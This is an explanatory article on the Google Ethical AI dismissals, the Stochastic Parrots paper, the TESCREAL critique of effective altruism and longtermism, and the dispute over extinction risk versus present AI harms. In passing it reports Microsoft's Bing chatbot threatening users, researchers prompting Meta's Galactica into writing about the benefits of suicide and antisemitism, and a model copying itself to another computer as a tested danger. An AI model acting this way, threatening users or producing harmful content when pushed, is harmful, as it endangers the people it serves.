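# The Google Ethical AI dismissals and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

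## What happened at Google, and how did people in AI safety react?

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. Gebru left Google on 2 December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintains that she resigned, but Gebru says the company fired her. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and became a leading critic of effective altruism and longtermism, which have a large influence on AI safety research.

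### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms deployed AI does to people now. A typical concern is a program that helps courts predict who will reoffend and wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones. The field developed around an academic workshop on fairness in machine learning, which first met in 2014.

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as humans intend, which its researchers call alignment. Many of these researchers fear a catastrophe in which a very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. They usually have in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, although definitions differ. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin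 of humanity's prospects.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. Longtermists tend to give existential risks great weight, since extinction would prevent all of those future lives. These groups overlap, but many effective altruists work on global poverty, and some AI safety researchers are neither effective altruists nor longtermists.

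### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 to work on fairness in machine learning. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, the Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to manage them. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, had published evidence that commercial face-analysis services classified the gender of white men almost perfectly but made many errors on Black women.

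The fullest account of what followed is *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, by the Wired journalist Simonite (2021). The team of about a dozen people had some successes at Google. It persuaded engineers to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies, and Google's cloud division adopted its "Model Cards", short public statements of where an algorithm works well and where it fails.

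Relations with management were still poor. In late 2018 Gebru and Mitchell told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, that a colleague faced accusations of sexual harassment and that the division gave women lower positions than less qualified men. Dean disputed the claim about positions and said he would look into the harassment accusations. In 2020 the team spent months negotiating with Google's sister company for self-driving cars, Waymo, over a plan to test whether Waymo's pedestrian detection worked equally well for all skin tones. Google told Bloomberg that many accounts of how it handled complaints were inaccurate.

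### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. The same month, Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two began writing a paper with Mitchell and several others.

Language models learn to predict pieces of text from the surrounding text, and developers had been building ever larger ones. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and its Switch-C, from early 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether such models could be too big. It drew on earlier studies rather than new experiments to make three main arguments.

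One concern was the energy and money needed to train large models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that a single training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That was an extreme case. The same research estimated that one ordinary training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also argued that people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of climate change, while the largest models serve English speakers, and that the expense of training keeps poorer institutions out of the research.

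Bender and colleagues also worried about the training data. Developers collected so much text from the web that nobody could check it, and the paper argued that size did not make it representative. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters could make the data even less representative. One large data set left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which would also remove much writing by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such data repeats its prejudices and passes them on to readers and later models. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

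The title comes from the argument about meaning. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models learn only the form of language and have no access to what it refers to or to anyone's intention in using it. On this view, a model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", like a parrot guided by probabilities, and the danger is that people trust its output because of meaning they have read into it themselves. In one case the paper recounts, Facebook's translation software rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The claim that models understand nothing is the most philosophical part of the paper, and the arguments about cost and data do not depend on it, since a model can reproduce a slur whether or not it understands the word.

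The body of the paper does not mention existential risk or AGI. Its conclusion warns of "extreme harms" from software that convincingly imitates people, but the harms it lists are on the scale of stereotyping, extremist ideology and wrongful arrest. The acknowledgments thank two people interested in the longer-term risks of AI, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had both contributed to OpenAI's 2019 report on how to release language models.

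### Gebru's departure

On 19 November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru in a video call to retract the paper, which had already been submitted to a conference, or to remove the Google employees' names from it. She set a deadline of 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had instructions to read her a document listing the paper's faults but not to give her a copy. Gebru replied with six pages of comments and questions. The following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

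Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. She sent the other email to an internal list for women in Google's AI division and their allies. In it she described the order to retract, accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results.

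On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions. According to Simonite, she wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday when she heard the news from one of her staff.

Dean gave Google's version in an email to employees the next morning, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full along with Gebru's message to the list. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". Gebru denies that she offered her resignation and has called what Google did "resignating" her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported at the time that, by her account, she had asked to negotiate "a last date"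 after her holiday. The two sides agree on most of what she wrote. She did say that she would leave if Google refused her terms, which gives the company's account some basis. But it looks much more like a dismissal in one respect, because she proposed to leave later and by arrangement, but Google ended her employment at once and gave her conduct as a reason.

They also disagree about how the paper was reviewed. Dean wrote that the authors had shared it one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts can be true, since informal notice is not formal review. But several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly. Dean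 had known of the paper since October and had told Gebru that he would learn from reading it.

Dean said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", in particular on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. The published version does discuss methods for shrinking models, though its emissions figures come from a 2019 study. It also cites web pages consulted in January 2021, after Google had reviewed the draft the previous November, so it can't show what that draft left out. Many AI researchers found the objection odd because the usual response to a missing citation is to add it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the authors had collected comments from the people they cited and were planning revisions when the order came. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

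Google's reasons remain uncertain. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper. Some employees thought its subject was too close to Google's search and advertising businesses, which were beginning to rely on language models. Others suspected rivalry with other Google teams working on responsible AI. Gebru spoke publicly of racism, sexism and censorship, but said in mid-December that she was still trying to work out what had happened and did not think it was "just about this paper".

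Her supporters circulated a petition that described her exit as the result of "unprecedented research censorship" and, as Gizmodo reported, called on Google to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. By 4 December more than 1,400 people had signed, nearly 600 of them Google employees, according to Fortune. By 15 December over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society had signed. The next day the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2020) reported that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior post and wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her.

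### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's removal. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had made about incidents of discrimination. In January 2021 Google locked her account. Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?* quotes a Google statement that the account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts".

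Five weeks later Google fired Mitchell. The company told Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) that a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and "private data of other employees". Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that Mitchell had written on Twitter that Gebru's firing had caused "a domino effect of trauma" in the team and that Google was punishing its members for that trauma. Her lawyers said that she had lost her job after "raising concerns of race and gender equity". Their statement addresses Google's motive but leaves open whether copying the files broke company rules, since a company can enforce a real rule against someone it already wants to fire.

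Dean later told staff he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's exit more sensitively. Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had made research review more consistent and transparent "after a prominent researcher left", wording that fits its original position that she had resigned. Gebru's book-length account, *Deep Unlearning*, is due from Verso in March 2027.

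The two sides argued about language models, the freedom of company researchers to publish, and the treatment of women and Black employees. Neither brought up existential risk. At a 2016 conference, Gebru had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. In a post to AI researchers afterward, she wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community".

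### Reactions on LessWrong and the EA Forum

People concerned with AI safety discussed the case on LessWrong, a rationality forum that has long been a centre of debate about alignment, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for effective altruism. On the day Google fired Mitchell, a Google employee posted *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* on LessWrong, complaining that nobody else had written about the matter since Gebru's firing.

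The author had little interest in the content of Gebru's work and ranked energy use low among the ethical problems of AI. The post is about how a future solution to alignment might reach the people who need it. The author argued that large organisations will be able to build AGI some years before small ones because they have more computing power, and that an aligned system will take between two weeks and five years longer to build than an unaligned one. Whoever finds a solution must therefore get it into a large company's projects quickly, before AGI becomes cheap enough for someone careless to build. The author saw an in-house ethics team as the natural way to do this, and put the chance that such a team would impose an alignment plan, if it had one and was in a position to, at 80% or more, compared with about 30% for any other team.

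For that to work, an ethics team must be able to change what other teams do. Gebru and Mitchell had tried, and in the author's view Google had retaliated. If the company would not tolerate criticism about racial fairness and climate change, causes most of its employees would probably support, it was unlikely to accept costly delays for the sake of alignment. The author had considered this approach the most likely route to a very good future and wrote of feeling despair. The percentages are one person's guesses, but the worry about in-house teams does not depend on their exact values.

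In the replies, a Microsoft employee doubted that ethics teams would ever press for alignment, because those teams worry that AI will be biased or make mistakes, while LessWrong's users worry that it will be too good at pursuing the wrong objective. The post's author disagreed and thought that failing to see the two concerns as connected might be the biggest problem in both fields. Another commenter predicted that any team close to building AGI would hide this from an ethics panel. Some readers were reluctant to discuss the case at all. One explained the post's downvotes by saying that the events had nothing to do with alignment and were "the focus of a current battle in the culture war"; another had learned what mattered for governance from the paper itself and preferred to ignore the rest. When someone asked why Google was in the wrong, the author replied that the argument would stand even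 if both dismissals were justified. That claim is too strong, because if Google fired Mitchell simply for removing confidential files, her case is little evidence of what happens to people who press for safer AI.

*Google's ethics is alarming*, an EA Forum post by someone who was also working on the ethics of recommendation algorithms, called the situation "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance". The post presents a video arguing that Google was racing to improve its AI while going after employees who raised concerns, and complains that even effective altruists were neglecting the issue. Commenters objected that the video left out Google's side, including its criticisms of the paper, Gebru's email about diversity work and the allegation that Mitchell had shared documents. One commenter felt torn, thinking that researchers at Google should be free to expose ethical problems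 but that Gebru and Mitchell were perhaps too combative to lead an ethics team.

A later EA Forum post defended the researchers more firmly. Its author called both dismissals unfair, saw them as a warning about the power of a few technology companies, and wanted Gebru and Mitchell to receive as much support as possible. The author thought researchers like them should be natural allies of effective altruism, although by then Gebru had begun to attack the movement in public.

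## Why does Gebru reject effective altruism and longtermism, and does the TESCREAL label hold up?

Gebru objects to what effective altruists fund and how they decide what matters. Her main ally is Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Gebru and Torres reject a kind of calculation that longtermists use to compare existential risk with other problems.

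### The longtermist arithmetic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave a well-known version in a 2013 paper on existential risk. He started from 10¹⁶ future human lives, a number he considered conservative because it leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers. A billion people at a time, living a hundred years each, would reach that total in a billion years. Suppose somebody could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million:

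10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Multiplying the number of lives at stake by the change in probability gives 100 million lives saved "in expectation". On this reckoning, the tiny reduction in risk is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain.

By the same multiplication, a tiny cut in risk can outweigh any harm to people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, or 0.00008% of 10¹⁶ future people, so cutting the risk by 0.00008 percentage points would be worth as much as all 8 billion lives. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig discussion with Gebru, Torres used a larger estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people, which makes the 1.3 billion now living in poverty negligible by comparison. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres left longtermism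 partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and fears that people who expect a paradise will excuse whatever seems necessary to reach it.

Gebru first heard the argument more than ten years before that discussion, when an acquaintance back from an EA conference told her that even a tiny chance of a superintelligent machine wiping out humanity made AI the most important thing to work on. She thought this was ridiculous. She thinks the reasoning suits billionaires, because someone like Elon Musk can use it to conclude that racial discrimination in his factory is a small matter compared with saving humanity. She already disliked effective altruism's use of data to direct donations, which she found abstract and remote from the people around the donor.

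Longtermists have replied that their case does not depend on such tiny probabilities. An EA Forum post, *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that Bostrom's early statement was very counterintuitive. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century and suggests that good policies could reduce the risk by 1–10%. Even if that means only a hundredth of Ord's one in six, and the catastrophe is extinction, the expected saving is about 13 million lives among people alive today. Someone could think that worth some effort without counting future generations. But higher probabilities do not address Torres's fear about what the end might justify, because they give the future even more weight against the present.

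High estimates of risk also weaken Bostrom's calculation. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations inflate the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with how risk accumulates over time. If humanity faced a one in six chance of catastrophe every century, it would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and roughly one chance in 80 million of lasting a hundred. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries. Longtermists can answer that the danger will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period, but then the calculation depends on that forecast too.

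In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defends longtermists by pointing to how they behave. Philosophers in the movement generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and people who work on AI risk usually do so because they expect advanced AI soon. Large EA funders divide their money between present and future causes, since the best opportunities in any one cause run out. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. This is good evidence that effective altruists do not neglect people alive today. It is a weaker defense of the theory, because Brennan admits that effective altruists find it hard to give a principled reason for where they stop following it.

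Torres's one example from practical politics is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community around LessWrong, has supported a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research without saying how to enforce it.

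Some effective altruists accept that the problem is real. One EA Forum commenter, responding to *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay by James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, conceded that the moral theories common in EA would justify killing innocent people in some imagined cases. The commenter saw a practical version of the problem in AI. Pressing ahead with AI may expose everyone alive to a risk of death, delaying it may prevent a large future population from existing, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two.

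### The Wired article

Gebru made her best-known attack on effective altruism (EA) on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Her Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) argues that rich people close to EA fund "AI safety", and that their money helped to found or finance OpenAI and Anthropic. It says those companies then race to build larger models, which harm people in marginalised groups.

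The funding Gebru describes is real, but some of it is more clearly connected to effective altruism than the rest. She reported that Anthropic had raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, all donors to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried's charity was also sponsoring a safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. The evidence of a connection is weaker for OpenAI. Musk and Peter Thiel were among the backers who committed $1 billion to it in 2015. Gebru links them to effective altruism by noting that both had spoken at its conferences and that Musk had called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy". This shows sympathy with the movement, but not that they backed OpenAI as effective altruists.

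It is harder to show that this money caused the race. Gebru dates the race from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, but Google was already building large language models with its own money, and some of her examples of careless products come from companies that she does not connect with EA donors. Meta took down a public demonstration of its Galactica model after three days because researchers had got it to write about the benefits of suicide and antisemitism. OpenAI stopped people from sharing realistic generated faces on social media, then lifted the restriction in what looks like ordinary commercial competition, after start-ups such as Stability AI called measures like it "paternalistic".

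Gebru herself has described OpenAI as "essentially bought by Microsoft". According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the companies' agreement treats AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Torres partly accepts that profit explains the race to AGI. In an interview, *TESCREALism* (Sirius, 2023), Torres named the profit motive and ideology as the race's two causes, and said that ideology did not explain AI in general.

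Gebru and Torres have better evidence about how the companies began. Torres notes that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, attended transhumanist conferences, and that his co-founder Shane Legg received $100,000 from an institute devoted to the "singularity", a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Musk and Thiel helped to fund DeepMind. By Gebru's account, Google's purchase of DeepMind led people who feared another company's AGI to create OpenAI and try to build their own, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not close enough to effective altruism. Beliefs about AGI therefore probably helped to create three of the leading companies, and donors who shared those beliefs provided Anthropic's early funding. Google, Meta and Microsoft might still have built large language models without those beliefs.

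Effective altruists mostly treated the article as guilt by association. A Substack post, *Against TESCREALISM*, makes the general objection that a donation from Thiel would not turn the Red Cross into a bad organisation. The comparison does not address Gebru's claim that research priorities follow funding. A donor to AI safety can choose which questions researchers study. On the EA Forum, one commenter dismissed articles of this kind as "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". Another thought Gebru was wrong to see safety research as a tool of its investors, but accepted the harms described in the Stochastic Parrots paper and suggested that working on them would be the best way to prove her wrong.

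### The seven ideologies

While writing about the beliefs behind AGI, Gebru and Torres found themselves listing the same movements for one person after another. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the main EA organisation. Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that an acronym made the story easier to tell. The pair used "TESCREAL" publicly in 2023, and the journal First Monday published their paper in April 2024.

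TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and extropianism was their first organised movement, prominent in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Modern cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means Yudkowsky's community, which tries to improve how people reason.

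In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that the paper presents the seven ideologies as overlapping communities with shared origins, and that figures such as Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman belong to several of them. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but concede that not everyone building AGI holds such views.

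Brennan finds the TESCREAL label somewhat useful because it identifies assumptions that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay would lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice this common ground, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres attributes the premises of the debate to everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

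Remarks by Gebru and Torres suggest a looser group than the acronym does. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the last three movements in the acronym did not have to be transhumanist, and proposed that the common thread was a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres replied that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. The seven movements still share people and institutions and strongly resemble one another, but these remarks leave no doctrine that all seven require.

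Torres has since denied calling every effective altruist a TESCREAList and has excluded people who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. Torres also agreed with Sirius that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists, but suspected that such ideas were "the water that these people swim in". This is a reasonable claim about a culture, and it means that knowing someone is an effective altruist is little help in judging whether the label fits them.

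Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh, a neuroscientist, object to the label from the political left. They regard the attack on TESCREAL as a kind of conspiracy theory and defend a left-wing futurism against it, and were still doing so on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). A hostile blog post, *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), quotes Hughes's account of "technoprogressivism", which he traced to Condorcet, Thomas Paine and socialist, anarchist and Marxist thought. In this view, automation can free people from labour, provided they act collectively to make that happen.

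Torres told Sirius that transhumanists like Hughes exist but that Hughes has little influence compared with Bostrom, and that the label is meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements. Torres may be right about who has had power in Silicon Valley, but a term that picks out the worst aspects of transhumanism cannot also be evidence that transhumanism is bad.

### The link to eugenics

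Gebru has said that eugenics first interested her in the subject, and that she was surprised the link was so direct. The paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second looks to genetic engineering and other technologies to alter people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which Gebru and Torres see as linking the two waves and as the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle. The connection to AGI is partly through Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who popularised the term "AGI" and hoped to create beings that would succeed humanity.

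This ancestry doesn't show that any present-day belief is false. Hughes traces transhumanism to more attractive ancestors, Paine and the utopian socialists, but neither lineage settles whether people should try to live longer. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an EA Forum post, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to Christian debates about the millennium in the early and middle twentieth century. If a view could be discredited by its origins, this history would count against theirs too.

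A state that sterilises people also differs morally from parents who choose a treatment. Torres doubts that the difference would last, and argues that even a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. But Torres told Sirius that changing inherited genes to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, and was mainly worried that this would lead to enhancement.

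Gebru and Torres also make a claim about the present, which deserves more weight. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", and the result is systems that harm marginalised groups. The paper's evidence includes offensive statements by leading figures, a general preoccupation with IQ, and support for the work of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. People who cite Murray with approval should have to defend doing so, whatever their movement's ancestry. But a collection of quotations cannot show how common an attitude is, and Gebru and Torres still need to connect these attitudes to what the models do. The Stochastic Parrots paper had offered a more immediate explanation, that biased output comes from biased training data.

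Other writers continue to relate AI to the legacy of eugenics. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book that makes this connection and treats AI systems as a source of discrimination.

### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres describe the hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone as two sides of the same coin. Torres divides people who share the TESCREAL vision into accelerationists and doomers. Both groups imagine digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first. An essay from the Social Science Research Council lends this some independent support. It draws on the scholar Robert Geraci's work on "apocalyptic AI" and finds a pattern in the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that is familiar from Jewish and Christian writing, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden.

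Even so, calling the two camps two sides of the same coin understates their disagreement over whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite laws, even if they share hopes for the distant future. A forecast can also resemble a religious prophecy and still be correct. Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists who look for meaning in improving the world, and thinks Torres has just chosen a different utopia, since Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. That last criticism does not apply to Gebru, who describes herself as a technologist and wants people to build different things.

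Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn about extinction, do not fit the theory easily. Gebru agrees that neither belonged to the TESCREAL bundle for most of his career. She links Hinton's alarm to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. She may be right about how they came to their views, but critics would still have to respond to their arguments.

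### Systems that nobody can test

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument in the paper that does not depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers normally decide what a product is for and under what conditions it should work, and then test whether it does. A pedestrian detector, for example, should find people of every skin tone at night and in the rain. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They call such systems "unscoped". If a company offers a model for any task, testers cannot work out which tasks it should and should not perform.

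Definitions of AGI give testers little help. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To write tests from that definition, a tester would first have to decide which work counts, who will use the system and which failures would be dangerous.

Developers do test general models. They can check whether a model helps people make weapons, or how often it makes mistakes when summarising medical notes. Such tests can justify a particular use or reveal a particular danger, but they cannot show that the model is safe for whatever its next user asks of it. The argument therefore holds against a general promise of safety, but it does not show that testing is useless.

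Others have reached similar conclusions without discussing eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks researchers to set specific engineering and social goals and to allow for many worthwhile approaches. Bengio, whose turn to existential risk Gebru regrets, argued with Cohen, Kolt and others in the journal *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

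Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Gebru's example in Wired was Te Hiku Media, which made language technology to help revive te reo Māori and licensed its data so that Māori would benefit first. A tool like that has a clear purpose and a community that can judge whether it works. It also lacks the flexibility that attracts people to general models, and advocates of narrow systems have to show that the extra safety is worth that loss.

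## Does talk of extinction draw attention from the harms AI does now?

Gebru's attack on effective altruism includes the charge that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from the harms AI does now. Many people accept this without sharing her views on eugenics or transhumanism. The charge predates ChatGPT, but it became a public dispute in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

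### The pause letter and the *Nature* editorial

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Musk and Bengio. The letter opened with a warning about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and its first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper.

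Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had co-written that paper, objected in a joint statement. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and damaging the supply of reliable information, and a few people were gaining too much power. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

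The statement's claim that the letter addressed none of these harms went too far, since the watermarks praised earlier in the same statement are a response to synthetic media. The Future of Life Institute also denied neglecting present harms. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a page on which the institute acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage and the concentration of economic power. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that citing someone meant only that the person cited endorsed that particular sentence. But Mitchell and her co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper did not endorse the sentence about human-competitive intelligence that cited it, so the citation failed by Tegmark's own standard. Mitchell's complaint, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, was about priorities: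 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In May, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

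In a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather, but their managers overruled them and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought one in 100 more realistic. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights.

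On this view, the burden of proof is heavier for those who want to set the danger aside, because they need to be extremely confident. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident when leading researchers disagreed with them. He considers the objection that the rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Longtermists gave much the same answer about Bostrom's arithmetic, although Price's argument relies only on the eight billion people alive today.

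Price gives a good reason to take existential risk seriously. But a real danger can still draw too much attention from other problems, and his rule doesn't cover how to divide a limited budget. He answers that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway and would waste less effort if they considered them together.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to organise the extinction statement, developed that answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make systems behave as intended. For example, an American health care algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Another cause is pressure to save money or beat a competitor. They blamed this for Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot, which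 threatened users, and for the Dutch tax authority's use of risk profiles, which led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. They argued that independent audits, public control over computing power and human oversight of important decisions would address both kinds of harm.

Because present harms and extinction risks share causes, people working on them can cooperate, but they still have to choose where to put their effort. An auditor who checks whether a benefits system treats families fairly is not testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and Brauner and Chan accept that the work sometimes differs. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, also wanted both kinds of problem treated as urgent. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that she, Gebru and researchers from Google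 DeepMind had signed the same statement against AI harms.

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction was still common in 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applied it to data centres and AI weapons. Although the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter, he argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a constant focus on the end of the world was making AI's existing harms worse.

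The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean at least four things: that it makes the public care less about those harms, diverts money and researchers from them, fills governments' agendas, or helps companies escape responsibility. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a survey of what the public worries about cannot show what a foundation would otherwise have funded.

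### Public concern

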